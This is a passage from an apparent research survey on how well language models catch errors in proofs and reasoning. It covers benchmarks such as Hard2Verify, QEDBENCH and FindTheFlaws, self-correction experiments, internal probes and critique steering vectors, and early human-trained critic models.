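| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Scores in the last column can be compared with ProcessBench scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, drops from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama 3.3 70B drops from 58.0 to 2.5. The problems are harder, the solvers are stronger and the standard of proof is stricter, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences caused the drops.

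Weak critics failed by approving almost everything. Llama's score for the first error and its balanced accuracy of 49.4% together imply that it approved about 98% of the sound solutions and located about 1% of the errors. In one solution, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an identity for a single input and then asserted it in general. The annotators caught this, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted the step without mentioning the leap.

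Gemini scored 52.5 for a different reason, which is that it cleared only about half of the sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy on this task is also 52.5%, and the two figures can match only if the two shares are about equal. Yet Gemini scored 85.5 when Pandit and colleagues derived a verdict on the whole solution from its labels for each step. When they used the step labels to find the first error, instead of asking for it directly, Gemini's score rose to 62.8 and GPT-5's to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Labelling each step probably makes a model read more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps.

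More reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B judge every step, raising its score from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely improved the result.

Hard2Verify also helps to interpret DeepSeek-R1's trouble with its own output. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. Much of the gap seems to come from the errors themselves rather than from Gemini being worse at spotting its own mistakes, because GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and did better on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three solvers, and all three critics found its errors the easiest to catch.

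Pandit and colleagues see some reason for optimism because, on most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly in its own solution was higher than the share it had written correctly. However, a critic that approved every step would make these two shares equal, since it would agree with the annotators on only the sound steps. The result shows that these critics do better than blind approval, but it doesn't establish that finding errors in a proof is easier than writing a correct one.

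### University proofs

A critic trained on many competition problems may do worse on other problems, because competition problems have their own style. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics, in ten fields from analysis to graph theory. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote the proofs, and 48 experts graded them from 0 to 1. Each problem had two experts where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing grade of 0.9 or more.

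Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of them, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. These all count as misses, but a missed proof may be one that the experts considered nearly right, because the pass mark was 0.9 and the next grade down was 0.75.

False alarms were rarer. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, failing 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed. Its overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' figure, which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as the best alignment on strictness. The two figures are close partly because the model's two kinds of mistake offset each other. In 1,000 such proofs, 677 would be sound and 323 flawed. DeepSeek-V3 would fail 83 of the sound ones and pass 128 of the flawed ones, so it would pass 722 in total, 45 more than the experts.

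The models graded too generously in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's average grade was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous and penalise routine steps in complex analysis that an expert would accept. The scale's upper limit also contributes, because solvers did badly in combinatorics and very well in complex analysis, and a grader can hardly overrate a proof that deserves full marks.

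Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to grade proofs with denser mathematical typesetting more favourably, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no sign that models favoured proofs written by models from their own family.

They also conclude that better grading instructions help little. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a stricter one, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. But the experts had used only the general rubric, so a model that followed the stricter one would agree with them less. This makes the comparison weak evidence about whether better instructions help.

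### Right verdict, wrong step

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored critics' verdicts on proofs separately from the steps they identified as wrong. They had GPT-4o write proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and for 200 university problems. Experts then marked the first wrong step in each proof or confirmed that there was none. Six models read each problem and proof and either named the first wrong step or declared the proof correct. The table shows the models' results on the olympiad set.

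| Critic | Right verdict | Right verdict and right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% |

A sound proof that the critic accepts counts as a success in both columns, so the columns differ only on flawed proofs that the critic rejected while pointing to the wrong place. GPT-5.4 did this on 56 of the 350 proofs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did it on 81. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first by verdicts, but GPT-5.4 ranks first by location.

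GPT-5.4 scored 87.0% and 75.0% on the university problems. It identified the faulty step or accepted a sound proof in 87.5% of linear algebra cases but 50% of convex analysis cases, which had only 30 problems. The proofs came from GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. If weaker solvers make more obvious errors, as Pandit and colleagues observed, these critics would probably do worse on proofs by newer models.

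### Checking a proof in small pieces

A computer can check a proof with certainty if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. Checking an ordinary proof this way is harder because someone must first translate it, and Wang and colleagues identify two ways in which the result can mislead. Suppose a proof derives b from a and then c from b. A program may prove directly that c follows from a, and so accept the proof even though the step from a to b is false. The translation may also drop a condition or reverse an implication, so that Lean verifies a statement that isn't in the original proof.

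Their system is designed to avoid both problems. A model splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one. It selects the earliest step that looks suspicious, along with a few steps before it, and writes down what each must establish. The system translates each of these claims into Lean, and a separate check sends back any translation that changes the meaning. The system then tries to prove the claim in Lean or, if the claim looks false, to prove its negation or find a counterexample. If time runs out, the attempt doesn't count as evidence either way. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it.

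With this help, GPT-5.4's score for naming the right step rose from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad set and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university set. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rose from 53.7% to 74.0% on the olympiad set, slightly above the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 scored without help.

The two models benefited for different reasons. When Wang and colleagues still split the proof into small moves but removed the formal checks, Qwen scored 71.1%, so most of its improvement came from reading the proof in pieces. GPT-5.4 scored only 73.4% without the checks, so it evidently needed the formal evidence. When they relaxed the check on translations, GPT-5.4 fell to 70.9%, below its unaided score, so giving it formal proofs of mistranslated statements was worse than giving it none.

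Much research mathematics is still impractical to translate into Lean, because the formal libraries lack the necessary definitions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps a formal proof's division into pieces but uses ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and an argument for the conclusion. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A last step collects the objections and determines which ones matter.

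One example shows why this helps. An olympiad solution first proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but violates the second. The two passages may be far apart in a long proof, but the rewritten module puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the critic detected the difference.

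On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini as the critic and objections pooled across eight runs, the method and an ordinary prompt both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The 90% is not comparable with the scores of critics run only once, because pooling counts an error as found if any run objects to it.

Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction, with 109 known errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of these errors. Both methods also flagged several problems per paper that matched no known error, but some of these may be real mistakes that nobody has announced.

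Barkallah and colleagues built a stricter test, FirstProofGradingBench, from First Proof, a project in which AI systems attempt problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each attempt in the project's second batch. The team excluded one system whose proofs had too many errors, and kept only proofs that all the referees had judged essentially flawless or all had judged in need of major revision. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 distinct errors. A critic must correctly identify both where an error is and why it is an error.

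GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting found 54% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 66% with the modular method. About three quarters of its objections were justified in both cases. Further runs raised the modular method's figure to 71% but barely changed the ordinary prompt's. In a single run, the modular method found only about three more errors, too few to establish how large its advantage is. Three sound proofs are also too few to measure how often a critic rejects sound proofs. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it. This may have affected the scores, though it should have done so similarly for both methods.

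Current models may do better. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 100 research-level questions, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 44 in a single attempt in May 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra solved 91 in September. However, these scores measure solving problems rather than finding errors, and the later model could also search the web and run code.

### Medicine, law, code and Lojban

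*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison outside mathematics. It covers medicine, surgery, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic. Some flaws are errors that models made naturally, and others are inserted errors that experts wrote or reviewed. Each critic gave a verdict and described the error, and a Claude model decided whether the description matched the expert's. The critics date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's o3 was the strongest overall.

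The first figure in each pair below is the F1 score for the critic's verdicts, with sound work as the positive class. The second is the share of flawed items in which the critic described the right error.

| Material | Best model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 and 80% | 0.55 and 34% |
| Law | 0.90 and 82% | 0.91 and 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 and 82% | 0.94 and 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 and 87% | 0.92 and 87% |
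| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 and 77% | 0.89 and 60% |

The best models matched or beat the experts in almost every domain, though in Lojban only o3 reached the expert's level. The human scores are less reliable than they appear. The medical score comes from a single clinician, whose answers Recchia and colleagues compared with labels that several clinicians had produced together. A critic that approved every medical answer would have scored 0.44, not far below the clinician's score.

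Errors in science solutions were harder to find. On graduate-level questions with flawed solutions written by experts, the best verdict score was 0.80, and the best critic described the first error in 69% of cases. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the writer's in 79% of cases. With the correct solution, o3 could therefore identify some of the errors that critics missed.

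The hardest task used arguments about computer programs that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. For example, an argument might be right that a program is faulty but wrong about which line contains the fault. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of cases, and a human expert did so in 26%. Yeadon and colleagues found the same weakness in physics. The low human score also suggests that the task is partly ambiguous, since two good programmers may describe the same bad argument differently.

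Critics can also review the work of AI agents, which act in many steps and use tools. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, then tested it on records of agents failing at household tasks in a simulation, online shopping and general research questions. It found the earliest error in 54% of the records. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, found it in 28% with a simple prompt and 45% as part of a system built for debugging agents.

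### An error hunt in FrontierMath

Developers use FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, to compare solvers. It has 350 mathematics problems, many of them extremely difficult. Stump and colleagues recount that in May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected set a month later. It had found errors in 42% of the problems, revising 135 and removing 12.

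We can't tell from these two figures how accurate the AI review was. It flagged about 117 problems (a third of 350) as fatally wrong, and Epoch changed or removed 147, so at least 30 of the changes were to problems that the review had not flagged as fatally wrong. Some of those may have had only minor faults, and some of the review's flags may have been false alarms. Even so, the review led Epoch to correct or remove many faulty problems that the original checks had missed.

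Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with their own questions, where a review by language models flagged 16 possible problems. After corresponding with the contributors, the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in small ways, and removed 3. The review missed four other wrong answers, which were found only when models tried to solve the questions. For three of these four, the contributor replaced the official answer with GPT-5.5 Pro's.

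## Do models miss errors because they lack the ability or because they fail to use it?

Models miss errors for both reasons, and the balance depends on the error. When researchers insert a simple mistake, a small change to the prompt often makes a model catch it. When the model made the mistake itself, such changes seem to help in about one case in ten. If a model already has the ability to find an error, training only needs to teach it when to use that ability. Otherwise, training must first teach it the mathematics or the method of checking.

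To test for unused ability, researchers change something that carries no information about the error, such as the wording of the prompt. If the model then finds the error, it already had the ability, but a model that still misses it may also have the ability, because another prompt might have worked. In many of the studies below, the change may have carried some information about the error.

### Judging compared with critiquing

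In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model can tell that an answer is bad without being able to say what is wrong with it. They compared a model's ability to generate answers (G), discriminate between good and bad ones (D) and write critiques (C). They trained one model on all three tasks together so that training would not favor any one ability.

The three tasks have different outputs, so the researchers score each ability by the quality of the answers it yields. For G, they take a single answer. For D, the model writes two answers, and they keep the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw. For C, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the faults are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious fault. Choosing between two answers to the same question has an advantage over measuring plain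 accuracy, because a model could get many verdicts right just by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help it choose between the two.

The score is a win rate against an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. G scores 50% by definition. Even a perfect selector cannot reach 100%, because the ordinary answer is sometimes the best one available. Suppose the ordinary answer is one of the N candidates. With probability 1/N it is the best of them, so the selector picks it and ties with it. Otherwise the selector wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

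(1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N = 1 − 1/(2N),

which is 75% for two candidates. All the scores of a useful selector fall between 50% and 75%, so a gap of a few points is a substantial part of the range.

The gap between D and C is the most relevant one here. A positive gap means that the model selects better answers through its yes-or-no judgement than through its critiques, so its critiques leave out some of what it uses to judge. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that involves setting each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. It may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE.

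Two opposing biases make the gap hard to interpret. Because a person rejects invalid critiques, the critic can benefit from low-confidence guesses, which lowers the measured gap and may contribute to the negative values. The discriminator, however, can use cues unrelated to any specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and infer that this person's summaries tend to have faults. The positive gap for summaries is thus evidence that models leave some information out of their critiques, but part of that information may be useless in a critique.

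### Finding and correcting in 2023

Tyen and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the main obstacle was finding the error. Their test set, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, keeping track of objects that people swap, and closing sequences of brackets. In one sorting chain, PaLM 2 compares four words correctly but leaves out "hypochlorite" when it writes down the order.

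People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4 was the best of five models, but even its best method, giving a yes-or-no verdict on each step, found the right location or correctly reported no mistake in only 52.9% of cases. It scored 39.8% when it read the whole chain of reasoning at once. When it reasoned at length about each step, it scored 43.4%, partly because it raised more false alarms on chains that had no mistakes. Missing knowledge seems an unlikely explanation for such easy material, although PaLM 2 was also bad at solving these tasks.

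Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce something different, and continued from there. Depending on the task, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers supplied a random location. Up to 11% of the right answers became wrong. The correct location helped, but it also told the model that there was a mistake and that everything before it was sound. The experiment shows that PaLM 2 could often correct an error once it knew the location, but not whether it could have found the error itself under better conditions.

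Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models without such help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
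| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to stop revising once the answer was right, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

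The loss of accuracy depends partly on how the request is worded. Llama 2's accuracy fell to 43.5% after a prompt to "report any serious problems you find", but only to 58.0% after a prompt to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

### What reasoning models changed

These results come from models that predate training specifically for reasoning at length. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the BIG-Bench Mistake test with models trained this way. Averaged over the five tasks, OpenAI's o3 located 84% of the mistakes, gpt-oss-120B 77% and QwQ-32B 74%. The paper compares these scores with about 40% for GPT-4, but that figure comes from GPT-4's worst method, reading the whole chain at once. The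 improvement is still large compared with GPT-4's best score of 53%.

A closer comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-30B, only one of which was trained to reason at length. In word sorting, the reasoning version located 51% of the mistakes and the other version located 3%. In the bracket task, the figures were 38% and 15%. The two versions scored nearly the same on arithmetic and object tracking. Reasoning training didn't help every model, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 25% on logical deduction, below GPT-4's 41%.

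This progress doesn't show whether the older models lacked the ability. Training a model to reason may add knowledge and methods, or it may only make it check what it could already have checked. A second experiment by von Recum and colleagues gives some support to the latter. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, altered them partway through, for example by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and let each model continue its own chain. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models recovered more reliably.

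Merely paraphrasing the chain of thought did more harm than inserting some of the false statements. The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues identify as a central part of how these models recover. The models had already solved every problem in this experiment, so they had the ability, but whether they used it depended partly on how the reasoning was worded. Recovering from irrelevant or false insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

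### The same error from another author

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests more directly whether models fail to use an ability they have. It places the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then lets the model continue. When asked for the sum of 1 and 1, for instance, a model corrected the answer 3 if the user had supplied it, but not if it appeared in the model's own answer. The question and the error were identical, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

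The score is a "blind spot", defined as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when the same errors appear in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but 28% of them in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

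Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections for supervised fine-tuning, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of models correcting themselves reduced the blind spot by 76%, somewhat less than the word "Wait" did without any training. But every answer in these tests was wrong, so the tests don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The losses Huang and colleagues observed suggest this could happen often.

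The errors were also unusually easy to catch. Most had been inserted into sums as simple as 1 + 1 or into school-level problems. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These errors were hard cases, though, because the sample leaves out any that a model noticed while writing.

One likely reason models miss errors is that they often repeat as critics the mistakes they make as solvers. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with its own reasoning in DeltaBench may be an example. In *AudioProcessBench*, only two critics were better at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, and some of the strongest critics were noticeably worse at judging their own. A model that misinterprets a recording or relies on a false formula will tend to approve a step that contains the same mistake.

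Some errors are also too hard for the critic, regardless of their source. Tang and colleagues gave three models wrong solutions to correct. With the same prompt, the models corrected most of the wrong solutions to school-level word problems, but only 16% to 22% of those to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Twelve ways to check a proof

The most detailed case that models fail to use an ability they have concerns olympiad proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The models checked model-written proofs from three collections that human experts had graded. In the two collections graded out of seven, only proofs with full marks counted as correct.

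Averaged over three general prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent. When Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time was up to 25 percentage points lower for these models.

Most of the difference in accuracy came from misses. On average, the smaller models' miss rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false alarm rate was only 1.1 points higher. Naik and colleagues read the smaller models' explanations and identified two common ways to miss an error. In one, the critic repeats the flawed reasoning word for word and approves it. For example, gpt-oss-120B accepted a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way because it combined them the same way itself. In the other, the critic notices that an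 argument is incomplete, silently supplies the missing justification, and gives the proof credit for it, so it evidently has the mathematical ability to detect the gap.

To test how much ability went unused, the team selected 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code then wrote and refined prompts for gpt-oss-120B until the model caught nearly every error with at least one of them. Of the twelve resulting prompts, one instructs the critic to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and another to look for counterexamples to each lemma. A third makes use of silent repair by having the critic repair the proof and then reject it if the repair required real changes.

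Across all twelve prompts combined, gpt-oss-120B identified 137 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction implies 135). With only the strictest prompt, which makes rejection the default, it identified 108. A detection counted only if the explanation matched the description of the error, so the model could not get credit just by rejecting everything.

Naik and colleagues infer that small models already have most of the mathematical ability they need. The evidence is good for the gpt-oss models, since the 20-billion-parameter version also reported errors in 137 proofs, and about 85% of them matched the descriptions. It is weaker for Qwen3.5-35B, which found errors in only 90 of the 140 proofs with the same prompts. Perhaps prompts tuned to Qwen would have found more, but wording probably doesn't explain all 50 misses.

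The figure of 137 is also optimistic because the search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Claude Code had instructions to keep the prompts general, but one warns against false claims about the sizes of the pieces when an edge is removed from a tree, and gives a star-shaped graph as the counterexample. Another lists specific fallacies about prime factors. Such prompts give the model information about where errors of this kind are likely to be, in addition to encouraging it to look harder.

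Even if at least one prompt catches each error, the model is not a usable critic, because the user doesn't know which objections are correct. The researchers could pick out the right objection only because they already had a description of the error. A user could reject a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts produces an objection, but the worst prompt alone raised false alarms on 37.3% of sound proofs, so this rule would reject at least that many and probably far more. If twelve prompts each independently raised false alarms on 10% of sound proofs, the rule would reject 72% of them.

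Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for the best balanced accuracy. The resulting critic calls the model twelve times, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favourable. They report largest gains of 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in consistency. On one collection, ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% (a gain of 9.7 points), which is higher than that of the frontier models.

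Prompt variety mattered. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same result as an ordinary prompt, and running the best single prompt twelve times did worse than running the varied set. This fits Pandit and colleagues' earlier finding that a majority vote over repeated quick attempts barely improved how well a smaller gpt-oss model judged steps. Repetition removes some random mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake each time.

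The vote rejects a proof only if at least five verdicts are unfavourable, so it misses errors that only one or two prompts reveal. On the full collection from which the 140 proofs came, gpt-oss-120B with the vote still missed 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting missed 5% with a single call. The voting critic falsely rejected 14% of the sound proofs, the lowest rate of all. Much of the small model's weakness was thus a failure to use its ability, but it needed twelve calls to use that ability reliably and still caught fewer errors than the best model.

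### Signals inside the model

Another way to look for unused ability is to examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without reasoning training, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong chain as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right chains and 4.55 for wrong ones.

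Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them. A simpler explanation is that much of the probe's signal reflects the problem's difficulty, since the probe scored 0.79 after only the first step, often before any error had occurred. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. The wrong chains looked more suspect on average, but the differences were moderate, and very small in one of the four models.

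The probe also helped little in choosing among a model's answers to the same problem. With twelve answers per problem, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 62% using the probe's choice, 56% using a random choice, and 75% using the most common answer. A perfect selector would have scored 88%. Saunders and colleagues had compared two answers to the same question so that differences in question difficulty could not be mistaken for error detection, and by that standard the internal signal is weak.

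Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning. Altering the activations to remove the "error" component raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and at the strongest setting it lowered accuracy in the smaller model. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the answers that an answer key marked wrong raised accuracy by 1 point, so these models often couldn't produce the right answer when asked to revise a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to act on the signal, but they didn't test this.

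Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had more success at changing error detection in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied Qwen3-4B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B). They inserted an arithmetic error at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the inserted error "3 + 4 = 6", R1-32B reached $20 in its reasoning, but its final reply gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake.

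This happened in 55% to 78% of school-level problems for the three R1 models, and in 20% for Qwen3-4B, which more often corrected the error openly. Phan and colleagues take it as evidence of a hidden ability to criticise. They hid the original question to rule out the model solving the problem afresh, and most of the recoveries persisted. But the corrupted reasoning still contains the numbers 16, 3 and 4, so a model that adds 3 and 4 again while writing its reply will get 7 without detecting the error.

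The models rarely recovered from natural errors. The final reply corrected wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all the school-level problems, but this figure is low partly because the models seldom made mistakes on them. Among the chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, the final reply corrected 5% to 11%, depending on the model. Models in Tsui's experiment caught a similar share of natural errors when the errors appeared to be someone else's, though the two studies used different models and measures.

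To obtain their "critique vector", Phan and colleagues recorded the activations in one layer of the model while it wrote its final reply. They did this for 1,000 training problems, once with the inserted error and once without it, and averaged the difference:

v = average of (activations after recovering from the error − activations in the ordinary run).

Researchers can steer the model by adding v to the activations in that layer, or subtracting it, while the model works on a new task. The words most closely associated with v include "wait", "however", "nope" and "wrongly". The table shows the F1 score for locating errors without steering and the change in points with steering.

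| Model | ProcessBench | v added | v subtracted | BIG-Bench Mistake | v added | v subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | +2.4 | −4.9 | 55.1 | +4.6 | −5.4 |
| R1-8B | 41.2 | +2.1 | −1.9 | 25.8 | +7.5 | −6.3 |
| R1-14B | 73.1 | +2.1 | −1.8 | 50.7 | +1.2 | −3.0 |
| R1-32B | 77.3 | +2.3 | −3.3 | 53.3 | +3.4 | −2.9 |

The effect has the same direction in all sixteen comparisons, whereas steering with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The vector came from inserted errors, but these comparisons tested it on natural ones. The vector therefore seems to capture something that affects error detection, whatever explains the duck problem. In one example, R1-32B accepted the sum 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 without the vector, but correctly identified the total as 29 with it.

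But the gains are small. Adding the vector raised R1-8B's score on ProcessBench by 2 points, while Qwen3-4B, a model half its size, scores 39 points higher without any steering. Most of the difference between the two models must therefore come from something else. A vector from harder problems had stronger effects on the larger models. Adding it raised scores by up to about 5 points on olympiad-level problems, but subtracting it from R1-32B lowered accuracy by 20 points. Suppressing the ability is evidently much easier than strengthening it. In some settings, adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions, as one would expect if the vector partly makes models more likely to reject any solution.

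### How much training must add

For easy errors, training may add little beyond a habit of checking. A few thousand examples removed most of the blind spot Tsui measured, and one extra word removed more. A study that reports better error detection after training should therefore compare the trained critic with the untrained model under good prompts, and with a vote that uses as much computation. Otherwise, it may credit training with an improvement as large as the one Naik and colleagues got without changing the model.

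Training could still be worthwhile where prompts already work. It might teach a model to do in one call what now takes twelve, and to tell which of the errors it flags are real. With prompts and steering, it has been much easier to make models flag more errors than to make them better at telling flawed work from sound work. Examples of sound work are therefore probably as important in training as examples of errors, because a critic trained only on flawed answers could learn to object to everything.

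The evidence suggests that to catch natural errors on hard material, models need training that adds knowledge or new ways of checking. Changing the apparent author, asking for a revision and steering all left most of these errors in place. But these studies used small or older models, and von Recum and colleagues' results show that a new kind of training can change the findings considerably.

Early evidence suggests that a model can learn to find errors on one kind of task and apply the skill to another. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four tasks and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five in turn. It beat a much larger version without this training on four of the five held-out tasks, for example by 34% to 11% on the brackets task, but scored slightly lower on logical deduction. Its best score was 38%, well below the 60% to 70% that they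 estimated a critic would need for its reports to be worth acting on.

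## Can people teach a model to critique?

People can teach a model to critique by writing critiques for it to imitate or by rating the critiques it writes. OpenAI published the main study of the first method in 2022 and of the second in 2024. Both studies produced critics that helped people notice more errors, but the critics also reported faults that weren't there. Neither study tested whether a model trained with the critic's help turned out better.

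### Imitating human critiques

Saunders and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on critiques written by contractors. For their main task, summarising one aspect of a text, contractors wrote the questions, and a model trained on the contractors' own summaries wrote the answers. The contractors then listed each answer's faults, one per critique, and graded each fault from minor to critical. Critiques had to be specific, so "This answer could be better" didn't qualify. This produced 15,277 training critiques for the main task and 19,194 for other summaries and question answering. Contractors later made 41,724 judgements on whether the model's own critiques were valid and useful, which taught the model to score each critique's helpfulness.

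Contractors found the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of a general assistant built from the same pre-trained model, but much less often than critiques written by people. The researchers also point out that imitation limits the model, because it is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

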